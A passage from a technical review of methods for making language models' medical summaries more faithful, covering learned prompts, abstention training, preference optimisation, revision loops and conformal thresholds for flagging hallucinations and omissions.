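Tuning the whole model taught it the names task better but didn't help on the medical reports. Whole-model tuning with both losses raised Orca's average hallucination rate across all three tasks from 25.8% to 31.5%, whereas the learned vectors lowered it to 18.3%. For Vicuna, the two approaches gave nearly equal rates, 33.7% and 33.4%. Jones and colleagues suggest that changing all the weights gives a model more chances to learn accidental features of the task. Fine-tuning on real examples can also increase hallucination, as Seethakantha and colleagues found with doctors' summaries.

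### Did the reports become more faithful?

To check whether the models had just left things out, Jones and colleagues used software to count the medical terms in each report that appeared in the dialogue (supported) and those that didn't (unsupported). With the full method, Orca's reports had 19% fewer unsupported terms and only 1.4% fewer supported ones. That is encouraging, though the count doesn't measure how important the missing supported terms were. Vicuna's reports had on average 3.1 fewer unsupported terms but also 2.6 fewer supported ones, so much of its improvement may have come from writing less.

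The term counts also cast doubt on the comparison with whole-model tuning. With both losses, whole-model tuning removed more unsupported terms than the learned vectors did and left a smaller share of the remaining terms unsupported (29% against 32% for Orca, and 27% against 30% for Vicuna), but GPT-4 judged the learned vectors better. The gap between the two measures was wider still for Vicuna's vectors trained on names alone, where the number of unsupported terms halved while the hallucination rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose to 83.1%.

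Neither measure is reliable enough to settle this. The untrained models' reports had nearly ten unsupported terms each, yet GPT-4 found about half the reports free of hallucinations. Many of the terms were probably synonyms or extraction mistakes. In one case, the software extracted "rib" from the word "prescribe".

GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on its instructions. With a published prompt, the measured hallucination rates were below 3%, which the team considered far too low. They switched to a stricter prompt that had GPT-4 score each output from 0 to 10, and counted anything below 10 as a hallucination. That prompt is proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it scores reasonable inferences. The team doesn't report having clinicians check the verdicts.

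Still, the same judge and prompt assessed Orca's reports before and after training, so the judge's strictness alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. The result is good evidence that a learned prompt can make a model's medical reports more faithful, at least for one 2023 model with 13 billion weights. Both models could handle only 2,048 tokens of input and output combined, so a long consultation left little room for the report, and most hospital records wouldn't have fitted at all.

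A current model would probably copy names from a list almost perfectly, so it would learn little from this task and a developer would need a harder one. Jones and colleagues don't know which features of a task make the improvement carry over. Copying names may teach a model to take details from the source, but it gives no practice with negation or with distinguishing a treatment a doctor considered from one the doctor gave.

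Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, use more varied practice material but train the model's weights rather than a prompt. They generated 10,000 questions with passages that contain the answers. Some passages deliberately contradict common knowledge, so a model that answers from memory gets those questions wrong. When the team rewarded only correct short answers, the models began copying fragments of the passage and lost the ability to write longer answers. The team therefore had the model write a long answer too, and rewarded the long answer if the model could work out the correct short answer from it alone.

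This raised the average score of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights by 22.6% across 11 general tasks, including news summaries. So training the weights on artificial tasks can work, despite SynTra's results. But a long answer with the correct fact and two invented ones could still earn the full reward, which would be a problem in medicine.

### Training a model to abstain

Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, train a soft prompt to make a model answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. They call the method Responsible Contrastive Soft Prompting. Each training question comes with a correct answer and a hallucinated one, and the main part of the loss is

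(1 − *μ*) × L(abstain) + *μ* × L(correct) − *λ* × L(hallucinated) + *β* × change

Each L is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of that answer, so it is small when the model gives the answer a high probability. The loss for the hallucinated answer is subtracted, so training makes that answer less likely. The value of *μ* starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.9 or 1, depending on the model, so training emphasises abstaining at first and correct answers later. A separate loss on 27,000 trivia questions helps the model keep its ability to answer.

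Suppose a question asks which bacterium can cause stomach ulcers. The model gives each token an average probability of 0.5 in "*H. pylori*", 0.2 in "I don't know" and 0.1 in the false answer "*E. coli*". With *μ* = 0.4 and *λ* = 1, the first three terms give

0.6 × 1.61 + 0.4 × 0.69 − 2.30 ≈ −1.06

If the probability for "*E. coli*" falls to 0.01, the total drops to about −3.36, and it keeps dropping as the false answer becomes less likely. Training could keep lowering the total without limit and damage the model's other abilities. The change term prevents this by penalising changes from the original model's probabilities. When the team removed this term, hallucinations on a set of 217 questions about common misconceptions rose from 65.9% to 69.6%, a difference of eight answers.

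The medical test, MedHallu, consists of questions based on biomedical research. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table also includes a written instruction, "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer".

| Model and prompt | Hallucinated | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, question only | 62.0% | 9.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemma 3, written instruction | 66.7% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 3, learned prompt | 57.7% | 12.7% | 29.7% |
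| Llama 3.1, question only | 67.3% | 10.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1, written instruction | 47.3% | 37.3% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1, learned prompt | 64.3% | 16.7% | 19.0% |

Gemma gave fewer hallucinated answers and more correct ones, but the drop in hallucination could easily be chance. Siddiqui and colleagues report testing 500 questions, but their percentages only fit 300. If the test had 300 questions, Gemma gave two more correct answers and 13 fewer hallucinated ones, and a drop of 13 is only about one standard error.

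Llama abstained on 18 more questions, giving nine fewer correct answers and nine fewer hallucinated ones. The share of its answers that were wrong rose slightly, from 75% to 77%. The written instruction reduced Llama's hallucinated answers by 60 and its correct answers by 20, a much better tradeoff, but it made Gemma's results worse.

One possible reason for Llama's result is that the loss does not account for whether the model knows the answer. Every question in the main part of the training has "I don't know" as one of its targets, including questions the model could answer. This can make the model more inclined to abstain without teaching it when to abstain.

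### What would abstaining mean in a summary?

Siddiqui and colleagues tested only question answering, and their models received no source text with the medical questions. The hallucination rates therefore mostly reflect what the models could recall rather than their faithfulness to a source.

A model can decline to answer a question, but a summary covers dozens of facts, and refusing to write the whole summary would not be useful. The model would have to abstain on individual facts, usually by leaving them out. This is correct when the source doesn't support a fact, but if the source contains the fact and the model is merely unsure of it, leaving it out is an error of omission.

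Leaving something out without saying so can also mislead. Suppose a doctor asks about allergies and the patient's answer is inaudible. A scribe that omits the subject avoids inventing an allergy, but the next doctor may assume there are none. Writing "Allergies: answer inaudible, please check" would be safer. But a note that listed everything nobody mentioned would be unreadable, so the model would have to learn which gaps matter to the reader.

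A developer could train for this with pairs of transcripts that differ in one fact. In one version the patient reports a penicillin allergy, and in the other the answer is missing. The correct note would record the allergy in the first case and mark the answer as missing in the second. Unlike the loss above, these examples would teach the model when to abstain.

### Who can train a learned prompt?

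Like SPeC, these methods don't work through a commercial service that accepts and returns only text. To train the vectors, software must work backwards through the model's layers to calculate how a small change in each of their numbers would affect the probability of the output, which requires access to the model's weights. After training, the software must also insert the vectors among the model's embeddings.

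For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Jones and colleagues left it to future work to study models that are available only through a commercial service. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could train a prompt fairly cheaply. Training SynTra's vectors took one high-end graphics processor, compared with four for tuning the whole model. A hospital that buys a finished scribe would have to rely on the vendor to train the prompt.

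A learned prompt also works only with the model it was trained for, because another model's embeddings use different numbers. A developer who switches to a new model has to retrain the vectors and repeat the tests for hallucinations and omissions. Jones and colleagues suggest that SynTra could instead search for a prompt in ordinary words. A developer could find such a prompt with an open-weight model and send it to any commercial service, but would have to test whether it still reduced hallucinations there.

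## Does training on better and worse summaries make a model more faithful?

Calibration tuning is a second round of training, after ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to assign higher probability to better summaries of a record than to worse ones. Whether this improves faithfulness depends on how developers decide which summaries are better. If they rank by ROUGE, for instance, a summary that repeats unsupported details from the reference summary can rank above one that stays faithful to the record.

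### Ranking candidate summaries

In the most direct version, a model writes several candidate summaries of each source, and software scores them and numbers them from best to worst. For every pair in which candidate *i* ranks above candidate *j*, the loss is

loss = max(0, *f*(*j*) − *f*(*i*) + (*j* − *i*) × *m*)

Here *f* is the average log probability per token that the model gives a candidate, and *m* is a small margin. The required lead grows with the distance between the two candidates in the ranking.

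Take two summaries of the invented note about the woman with a cough. The better one includes "no known drug allergies" and the worse one "allergic to penicillin". Suppose the model gives the tokens of the better summary an average probability of 0.40 and those of the worse one 0.50. The average log probabilities are then −0.916 and −0.693, and with a margin of 0.001 the loss is

max(0, −0.693 + 0.916 + 0.001) = 0.224

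Training can lower this loss by making the better summary more likely, the worse one less likely, or both. If the two probabilities are swapped, the loss is 0 and the pair has no further effect. Developers usually add the ordinary fine-tuning loss to this one so that the model doesn't drift too far from normal text while it learns the ranking.

### Corrupted summaries as bad examples

A model's own candidates may all contain similar errors, in which case ranking them teaches it little about faithfulness. Researchers can instead take a good summary and corrupt it, for example by changing a drug or a dose. They then often use a contrastive loss, which compares the vectors the model computes while processing each summary:

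loss = −log [e^(sim(good, other good) / *τ*) / Σ e^(sim(good, bad) / *τ*)]

"Sim" is the similarity between two summaries' vectors, *τ* is a constant, and the sum runs over the bad summaries. Suppose *τ* is 1, two good summaries have a similarity of 0.8, and two bad ones have similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 to the first good one. The loss is about 0.54. If training lowers the bad summaries' similarities to 0.2 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.04.

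This loss trains the model to represent good and corrupted summaries differently. It doesn't directly make the model less likely to write a corrupted one, so any improvement in the model's own summaries is a side effect.

### The test on hospital stays

Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, tested both losses on hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. The hospital data included 41,705 stays for training and 1,861 for testing. The average hospital record was 8,175 tokens long, but they limited the model's input to 4,096 tokens, about half that length.

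For the ranking loss, fine-tuned PRIMERA and LongT5 models each wrote ten candidate summaries per hospital stay. The team ranked these by "relevance", a combination of ROUGE and BERTScore that measures similarity to the reference summary. They trained PRIMERA on four candidates at a time, the most that fit in memory.

The contrastive loss used 66 candidate summaries per hospital stay. The good ones were the doctor's reference summary and five GPT-3 paraphrases of it. The other 60 were corrupted copies of the reference. In some, a biomedical language model rewrote a quarter or three-quarters of the noun phrases. In others, software swapped half or all of the medical terms and numbers for others of the same kind, taken from the same patient's record or from elsewhere in the collection. Each training example used two good summaries and two corrupted ones.

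The team compared nine ways of choosing these four. The table shows the results for hospital stays as changes from the fine-tuned model, measured in standard deviations.

| How the team chose the examples | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.13 | −0.26 |
| Average quality | +0.16 | −0.29 |
| Largest quality gap between good and corrupted | +0.31 | −0.33 |
| Smallest quality gap | +0.30 | −0.08 |
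| Most varied wording | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Least varied wording | +0.32 | −0.04 |
| Corrupted summaries the model was unlikely to write | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Corrupted summaries the model was likely to write | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Good summaries with the most copying, corrupted ones with the least | +0.28 | +0.04 |

The faithfulness score rose every time. Averaged over all three subjects, the best negatives were corrupted summaries that the model was likely to write, which Adams and colleagues recommend. On hospital stays, however, these did no better than negatives the model was unlikely to write, and five other strategies beat both. Opposite strategies, such as choosing the largest or the smallest quality gaps, also gave nearly equal results, so the hospital results don't show a clear rule for choosing negatives.

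It's also doubtful that the score measured faithfulness in these records. One of its three parts, FactScore, uses a model trained to check scientific claims. The doctors' summaries averaged 0.52 on FactScore, but so did every kind of corrupted copy, including those in which software had swapped all the medical terms. On chemistry papers, the same swaps lowered FactScore from 0.76 to 0.65. In hospital summaries, FactScore mostly tracked how much text a summary copied from the record (a correlation of 0.78), so a model could raise it by copying more.

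The good examples were flawed too, because doctors' summaries in this collection often contain facts missing from the notes. The contrastive loss treats those summaries and their paraphrases as faithful. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less clear why the training helped.

People checked only the chemistry summaries. Chemists who co-wrote the study marked errors in three summaries of each of 25 papers. They found an average of 3.24 errors per summary from the fine-tuned model and 1.90 after faithfulness training. This is good evidence that the contrastive loss can reduce errors, though part of the reduction may come from shorter summaries. In the one example the paper prints, the summary written after faithfulness training is about half as long as the fine-tuned model's, and the chemist ranked it the least relevant of the three.

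### Why relevance and faithfulness conflict

Training for faithfulness lowered the relevance of hospital summaries by 0.09 on average. Some conflict between faithfulness and relevance is unavoidable when the reference summaries contain unsupported facts. For example, if a doctor's summary mentions a follow-up appointment that isn't in the notes, leaving it out makes the model's summary more faithful but less similar to the reference.

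Training on the relevance ranking raised the relevance score by 0.21 and the faithfulness score by 0.10. It also made the model copy more text from the record, which could explain the higher faithfulness score.

Adams and colleagues then tried choosing sets of candidates in which the relevance and faithfulness rankings agreed as closely as possible. On hospital stays, this raised faithfulness by 0.33 and relevance by 0.09. The resulting faithfulness score was the highest in the study, slightly above the best result with corrupted summaries, and the training used only summaries that models had written. The same doubts about the score apply, but the result suggests developers may not need to add artificial errors.

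Adams later reported in a doctoral thesis that clinicians found incorrect claims and critical omissions that existing automatic scores had missed. The 2023 results for hospital stays relied only on such scores, so they can't establish that calibration tuning made those summaries more faithful.

### From rankings to preferences

Most developers now do this kind of training with preference optimisation, which needs only pairs of outputs with one marked as better. A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss is

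loss = −log σ(*β* × [gain(better) − gain(worse)])

The gain is the change in a summary's log probability relative to a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.

Both gains start at 0, so the initial loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose *β* is 0.1, and training raises the better summary's log probability by 4 and lowers the worse one's by 6. The loss is then −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31. It would also be 0.31 if training lowered the better summary's log probability by 5 and the worse one's by 15. A low loss therefore shows that the model has learned the preference, but someone still has to check what it writes in place of these two summaries.

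Clinicians can supply the pairs of better and worse summaries, but their time is expensive. *TrueBrief* (2026) describes RAG-HAT, an earlier method from outside medicine. In RAG-HAT, a trained detector's findings guide corrections to flawed text, and each corrected version is paired with the original.

### Learning from a detector's corrections

Seethakantha and colleagues applied this idea to clinical summaries in May 2026. Their models wrote plain-language discharge instructions from the doctor's account of the hospital stay. The method works in five steps:

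1. The model writes a draft.
2. A detector marks text that the source doesn't appear to support.
3. The model receives the source and the marked draft, with instructions to remove or correct unsupported text, keep anything that is accurate and add important missing facts.
4. The detector checks the revision, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing more or reaches a fixed limit.
5. DPO trains the model on pairs in which the final revision is the better summary and the first draft the worse one.

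A hospital can stop after step 4 and use the revised summary, but then it has to run the detector and the revisions for every patient. Preference training does this work during development instead, so the trained model can write each summary in one pass.

The team tried two detectors. MedCat matches medical terms in the summary with those in the source, and MedAlign is a language model with a prompt based on annotation guidelines.

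Clinicians counted the hallucinations in each summary without knowing which method had produced it. For the main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, two of them worked separately and then resolved their disagreements. They also rated relevance, with higher scores being better.

| Model and method | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts | Total | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt only | not given | not given | 36 | 4.08 |
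| Llama, prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.23 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 |
| Llama, revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 4.20 |
| Llama, revision with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4.13 |
| Llama, revision with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 | 3.95 |
| Llama, preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3.90 |

Preference training roughly halved the hallucinations. Clinicians counted them, so the result couldn't have come just from the model learning to pass the detector. That makes the result much better evidence than the automatic scores in the 2023 study.

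The test was very small, though. The summaries came from a set that Hegselmann and colleagues built from only 20 source texts, and the average ratings are consistent with 20 summaries per method, each rated twice. If hallucinations were independent, a difference as large as that between 29 and 15 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Hallucinations tend to cluster in particular summaries, so the result is even less certain. The smaller drop from 29 to 22 with revision alone could easily be due to chance. The team also reported preference training only with the detector that worked best, which tends to make the method look better than it is.

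Preference training had mixed results on two smaller models. One clinician counted the hallucinations, which fell from 26 to 13 in Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) but only from 15 to 13 in Gemma 3 (4 billion).

The difference between GPT-5's 36 hallucinations and the small Llama model's 29 is well within chance, so the study doesn't show that the Llama model is more faithful. GPT-5 may also have included more facts, since its relevance rating was much higher. The counts also depend on the annotators. If there were 20 summaries, GPT-5 averaged 1.8 hallucinations per summary, whereas Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators found 0.45 per summary for the older GPT-4 on the same task.

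### What the detector can't teach

Preference training reduced unsupported facts from 21 to 7, which accounted for the whole improvement. Contradicted facts stayed at 8, more than half of the remaining errors.

This is partly because MedCat matches terms, so it misses errors that use terms from the source. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, for example, reports an AI summary that described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate".

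But MedCat's limits can't be the full explanation, because revision left only one contradiction with MedCat and only two without a detector. The instruction to compare the draft with the source may have been enough for the model to correct contradictions, regardless of what the detector had marked. DPO then trained the model to write more like the revised versions, but the trained model didn't check its own draft against the source. It may have learned to mention fewer doubtful terms in general, which prevents inventions but doesn't correct a wrong detail about a real treatment. If so, a hospital might get better results by having the trained model revise its summaries, but the team did not report testing this.

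Training can also pass on the detector's false alarms, and Seethakantha and colleagues acknowledge that both these and missed errors can limit the method.

### When a larger model writes the pairs

An earlier study, *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), shows how much depends on the quality of the pairs. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to create pairs for training two weaker models, GPT-2 and Llama 2. In one approach, the larger model made a doctor's summary worse by adding unimportant or false content and removing important facts. In the other, it edited a summary written by GPT-2 to improve it.

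A doctor and two medical students examined ten samples. They preferred the damaged summary to the doctor's original only 7% of the time, so those pairs were mostly in the right order. But they preferred the "improved" summary to GPT-2's original only 27% of the time when GPT-4 had written it, and 33% when GPT-3.5 had. Most of these pairs would have trained a model to prefer the summary that the annotators thought was worse. Llama 2 did much worse after training on these pairs than after ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-2 still improved, perhaps because even poor corrections contained something useful for such a weak model.

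Training on the damaged summaries worked better. Two medical students compared 50 summaries from each trained model with summaries from an ordinarily fine-tuned model. They looked for missing or incorrect information and had to choose a winner each time. Llama 2 trained on GPT-4's pairs with DPO won 60% of the comparisons, which could be chance. When trained with another loss, SALT, it won 74%, which is unlikely to be chance.

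SALT lines up the better and worse summaries word by word. It raises the probability of words that appear in both or only in the better one, and lowers the probability of words that appear only in the worse one. If the better summary has "aspirin 81 mg" and the worse one has "aspirin 325 mg", SALT lowers the probability of only "325", whereas DPO compares the probabilities of the two complete summaries. This makes SALT a natural choice when a small edit changes the meaning.

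The students' verdicts covered omissions as well as incorrect statements, so they don't show how much hallucinations fell. The training may have reduced omissions more than hallucinations. When GPT-4 was used to make summaries worse, the annotators judged that 72% of its deletions had the intended effect, but only 35% of its additions did. The better summary in each pair was also a doctor's original, which could itself contain unsupported facts. Seethakantha and colleagues avoid that problem because their preferred summaries are revisions checked against the source.

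### Revising without training

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) relies entirely on revision and doesn't change the model's weights. The system first selects the sentences of the record that seem most important, and the model writes a draft from them. The system then marks a sentence as doubtful if the model's attention to the source was low while writing it, or if a language model labels it as not stated in the source. The model rewrites the marked sentences, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop changing much, no new problems appear or the system reaches its limit.

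An LLM judge rated hallucination in summaries of hospital records from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). AgenticSum averaged 1.88, and Llama 3.2 on its own averaged 2.11. On SOAP notes, the averages were 2.08 and 2.20. The differences are small, and the judge was a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters.

A survey of 23 people found much larger improvements. On a cancer case, for example, the average severity rating fell from 4.13 to 1.96. But the survey used only three notes, and each original draft contained hallucinations. It shows that revision can repair a bad draft, but not how often it improves a typical one or damages a good one. Only four participants listed a basic medical degree as their highest qualification, and another four had doctorates, which could be in medicine or another field.

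Selecting sentences before writing also risks omissions, because the model that writes and revises the summary never receives the discarded ones. The paper's formula for selecting sentences seems to be wrong. It averages the attention weights from each word in a sentence to the others, but in a standard model those weights always add up to 1 for each word, so every sentence would get the same score. The software presumably works differently, but readers can't judge which facts it would discard without knowing how.

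### Did fewer hallucinations mean more omissions?

Omissions may be the bigger problem for doctors who use these tools. In the chart review study that described the aortic stenosis error, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing information more often than hallucinations.

Seethakantha and colleagues didn't count omissions, although Hegselmann and colleagues had counted missing key facts on the same task. Their closest measure, relevance, rose from 3.23 with a prompt alone to 3.90 after preference training. This is some evidence against a large increase in omissions, which makes sense because the revision prompt included an instruction to add missing facts. But among the methods that used revision, relevance fell at each step as hallucinations did. Revision without a detector had 31 hallucinations and a relevance of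 4.20, while preference training had 15 and 3.90. With so few summaries, this pattern could be due to chance, but we would expect it if a stricter check also removed useful content.

AgenticSum's summaries scored higher for completeness than the plain model's (3.43 against 3.25 on hospital records), despite the discarded sentences. But an LLM judge gave those scores, and LLM judges are poor at noticing omissions. Piya and Beheshti also say their system doesn't deal with subtle omissions.

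Training tends to improve whatever the developers reward, sometimes at the expense of other qualities. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, rewarding only correct final answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but fabrication rose from 16.5% to 31.8% and the answers covered less of the key evidence. Adding a reward for faithfulness reversed both the rise in fabrication and the loss of coverage. *DobicVLM* (2026), a system that writes chest X-ray reports, was designed to favour accuracy over completeness. Its completeness was 60.2%, compared with 70.0% for Gemini, and its developers attribute the difference to that choice. However, they compared two different models, so the reward may not be the only cause.

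Developers can reward both qualities at once. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) to write SOAP notes this way. GPT-4o first listed the claims in each consultation. The model then wrote three notes, and software measured the share of each note's claims that the dialogue supported (precision) and the share of the dialogue's claims that the note covered (recall). The reward was

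reward = 10 × (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

A model can't get a high reward by writing almost nothing. A note that made one true claim and left out 95% of the consultation would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, which gives a reward of about 0.95 out of 10. If the three notes received rewards of 8, 7 and 6, training would make the first more likely and the third less likely. It would not push the second in either direction, because its reward equals the average.

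On new consultations from the same collection, the share of unsupported claims in the notes fell from 15.6% to 10.1%, and the share of the dialogue's claims missing from the notes fell from 35.4% to 30.8%. On ACI-Bench, which the team had not used in training, unsupported claims fell from 11.4% to 9.2% and missing claims from 34.8% to 30.4%. Training a model to avoid both errors can therefore reduce both, at least by this measure.

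The evaluation used the same measure as the training reward, so the model may have learned to suit GPT-4o's way of listing claims. Jhaveri and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare notes written before and after training. GPT-5 counted fewer hallucinations and omissions in the later notes and chose them more often for completeness, but it chose the two versions almost equally often for factuality. The team reported no check by clinicians.

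## Can calibrated thresholds tell a clinician which sentences to check?

The most faithful model in Seethakantha and colleagues' test still produced 15 hallucinations, so a clinician would have to check its summaries. A detector could narrow the search, but the clinician can't tell from its scores which sentences are safe to skip. Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off for these scores, so that an average error rate on new cases stays below a limit the user picks. The method doesn't change the summary or need access to the model that wrote it.

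CARE, which Bedi and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind released in June 2026, applies this method to medical summaries. It puts red flags on summary sentences that may lack support and blue flags on source sentences that the summary may have omitted.

### Setting the threshold

An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, compares each summary sentence with the source and labels it supported, partly supported or unsupported. It does this five times, and the software averages the labels into a score, counting supported as 1, partly supported as 0.5 and unsupported as 0. For example, two "supported" and three "partly supported" labels give a score of 0.7. CARE flags every sentence whose score is at or below the threshold.

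To set the threshold, the team needs summaries in which the hallucinations are already labelled. GPT-5, a stronger model, supplied these labels. A threshold fails on a document if it leaves even one hallucinated sentence unflagged. Raising it flags more sentences, so the number of failures can only fall or stay the same. CARE uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(failures + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

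where *n* is the number of labelled documents. With 99 documents and a limit of 0.15, at most 14 of them may contain an unflagged hallucination. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 fails on 19 documents, 0.6 fails on 14 and 0.7 fails on 9. If these are the only choices, CARE picks 0.6, because 0.7 would flag more sentences than the limit requires.

The added 1 stands for the next document, which nobody has labelled. In the worst case the threshold fails on that one too, which makes 15 failures in 100 documents. If the new document comes from the same population as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so it has at most a 15% chance of being one of the failures. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Conformal Risk Control*. Their proof holds however poor the scores are, as long as flagging more sentences can never increase the loss. The scores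 therefore don't have to be the accurate probabilities that confidence calibration aims for.

If the score is poor, the clinician has more sentences to check. When Bedi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, CARE met the limit by flagging every sentence of every summary.

### Why omissions need two thresholds

To find omissions, the judge in CARE scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely it is that the summary leaves it out. CARE shows the sentence to the clinician if both scores reach their thresholds. With a threshold on importance alone, it would also show important sentences that the summary already covers. On consultation transcripts, CARE showed 57% of the sentences when it used importance alone and 29% when it used both scores.

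Setting the importance threshold first and adding the second one afterwards is simpler, but can miss more omissions than the limit allows, because some of the sentences the second threshold removes from the list are real omissions. Suppose the importance threshold catches 88 of 100 omissions, which is within a 15% limit. If the second threshold then drops 15 of the 88, the clinician never sees 27 of the 100. When the team tried this, the average share of omissions missed was between 19% and 50%, depending on the dataset.

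CARE has 441 candidate pairs of thresholds, and some could meet the limit on the labelled documents by luck. Trying every pair and keeping the one that meets the limit with the shortest list is therefore unreliable. The rule for a single threshold doesn't solve this, because it needs an order from strict to lenient, and one pair can be stricter than another about importance but more lenient about coverage.

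CARE uses a procedure that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learn then Test*:

1. Before using the labels, the software puts the pairs in a fixed order, starting with the lowest thresholds, which show the clinician the most.
2. For each pair, it assumes that the true loss is above the limit. The loss is the share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to show, averaged over documents. The software then calculates a p-value, an upper bound on the chance of seeing a loss as low as the one observed if that assumption were true.
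3. If the p-value is 5% or less, the software certifies the pair and tests the next one. It stops at the first pair that fails.
4. CARE uses whichever certified pair shows the fewest sentences.

Because testing stops at the first failure, the software can certify a pair that really exceeds the limit only if the first such pair in the order passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list of tests. CARE can then choose any of the certified pairs. The simplest standard correction for 441 tests would instead require each p-value to be below 0.05 / 441, or about 0.0001.

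If CARE misses no omissions in *n* labelled documents, the p-value at a 15% limit is 0.85^*n*, the lowest possible. This is 0.054 for 18 documents and 0.046 for 19, so the procedure needs at least 19. With fewer, CARE shows the clinician the whole source.

The test also leaves a safety margin, which shrinks as the number of labelled documents grows. Its formula requires the observed loss to be below about 6.5% with 86 documents and about 11% with 350. More labels therefore allow a shorter list. For the consultation transcripts, CARE showed 34 sentences per document with 25 labelled documents and about 17 with 75.

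### How much the clinician has to read

The main test used summaries that Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) wrote of five kinds of text. The team randomly split each dataset into calibration and test documents 100 times and averaged the results. Both limits were 15%.

| Summary | Summary sentences flagged | Hallucinations caught | Documents with an unflagged hallucination | Source sentences shown | Omissions caught |
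|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 13.7% | 87.5% | 12.2% | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| Hospital courses | 13.5% | 85.7% | 12.5% | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| X-ray impressions | 24.4% | 82.9% | 5.7% | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| Discharge summaries | 22.6% | 94.9% | 12.8% | 65.7% | 90.9% |
| Abstracts of research papers | 7.7% | 86.2% | 6.8% | 72.2% | 92.1% |

The hallucination flags look practical. CARE flagged fewer than four of the roughly 27 sentences in a visit note, and on average one of those flagged was a real hallucination. Across the five datasets, the results imply that 22% to 49% of the flags were correct.

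In one published example, CARE flagged six of the 33 sentences in a visit note for a 58-year-old man with heart failure. The six included both sentences that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported, one of which advised him to monitor his blood pressure and report changes. CARE also flagged a sentence about scheduling a follow-up appointment, which GPT-5 had labelled supported.

Most of this performance comes from the judge rather than the calibration. With a majority vote of GPT-5-mini's five answers, 18.3% of visit notes had an unflagged hallucination. Calibration lowered this to 12.2% by raising the share of flagged sentences from 11.7% to 13.7%. It changed almost nothing for X-ray impressions. Calibration mainly lets a hospital choose a limit in advance and find out how much reading that limit requires.

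To catch omissions, clinicians often have to read too much of the source. For hospital courses, discharge summaries and research papers, which had long sources and heavily compressed summaries, CARE had to show 62% to 72% of the source. For an average discharge summary, that was 236 of 359 sentences, or 66%. CARE caught 91% of the omissions, compared with about 66% if the same number of sentences were chosen at random, but a clinician who has to read two-thirds of the record gains little from having a summary. About 19% of the sentences shown were repeats, because staff copy text from one note to the next. Merging the repeats would shorten the list to about 190 sentences.

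The omission limit is also weaker than the one for hallucinations. If CARE misses one of 20 omissions in a document, that counts as a 5% loss rather than a failure. CARE missed at least one omission in 94% of the discharge summaries.

### What a 15% limit promises

The hallucination limit applies to all documents, including those whose summaries contain no hallucinations. If 30% of summaries contain a hallucination, a limit of 15% allows CARE to leave one unflagged in half of those summaries. If only 14 of 99 calibration summaries contain a hallucination, even the lowest threshold satisfies the rule, and CARE flags a sentence only when all five of the judge's answers are "unsupported". A hospital whose model rarely hallucinates would need a much lower limit for the flags to be useful.

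The limit is also an average, so it may not hold for a given patient or group of patients. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients have short records and 10%, probably the sickest, have long ones. CARE could leave a hallucination unflagged for 10% of the patients with short records and 60% of those with long ones, and the average would still be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes a method for filtering false claims that addresses this problem by enforcing the limit separately for each group. To do the same with CARE's omission test, a hospital would need at least 19 labelled documents from every group, and considerably more to keep the lists short.

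The hallucination guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration documents a hospital might draw. With 99 documents and finely graded scores, about one hospital in five would get a threshold with a true failure rate above 18%. The omission test gives firmer assurance because it has at most a 5% chance of certifying thresholds whose true loss is above the limit.

### Errors in the labels

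CARE controls errors as GPT-5 labelled them, and those labels are not always consistent. In the heart-failure note, GPT-5 labelled the advice about monitoring blood pressure as unsupported but accepted a later sentence saying that the patient would be monitored and should report any concerns. GPT-5-mini scored both sentences 0.10.

Two clinicians labelled 46 of the documents to test whether the thresholds worked for errors that people identify. CARE had flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinated sentences they marked, or 88%. That total counts a sentence twice if both clinicians marked it, so it covers only 53 different sentences.

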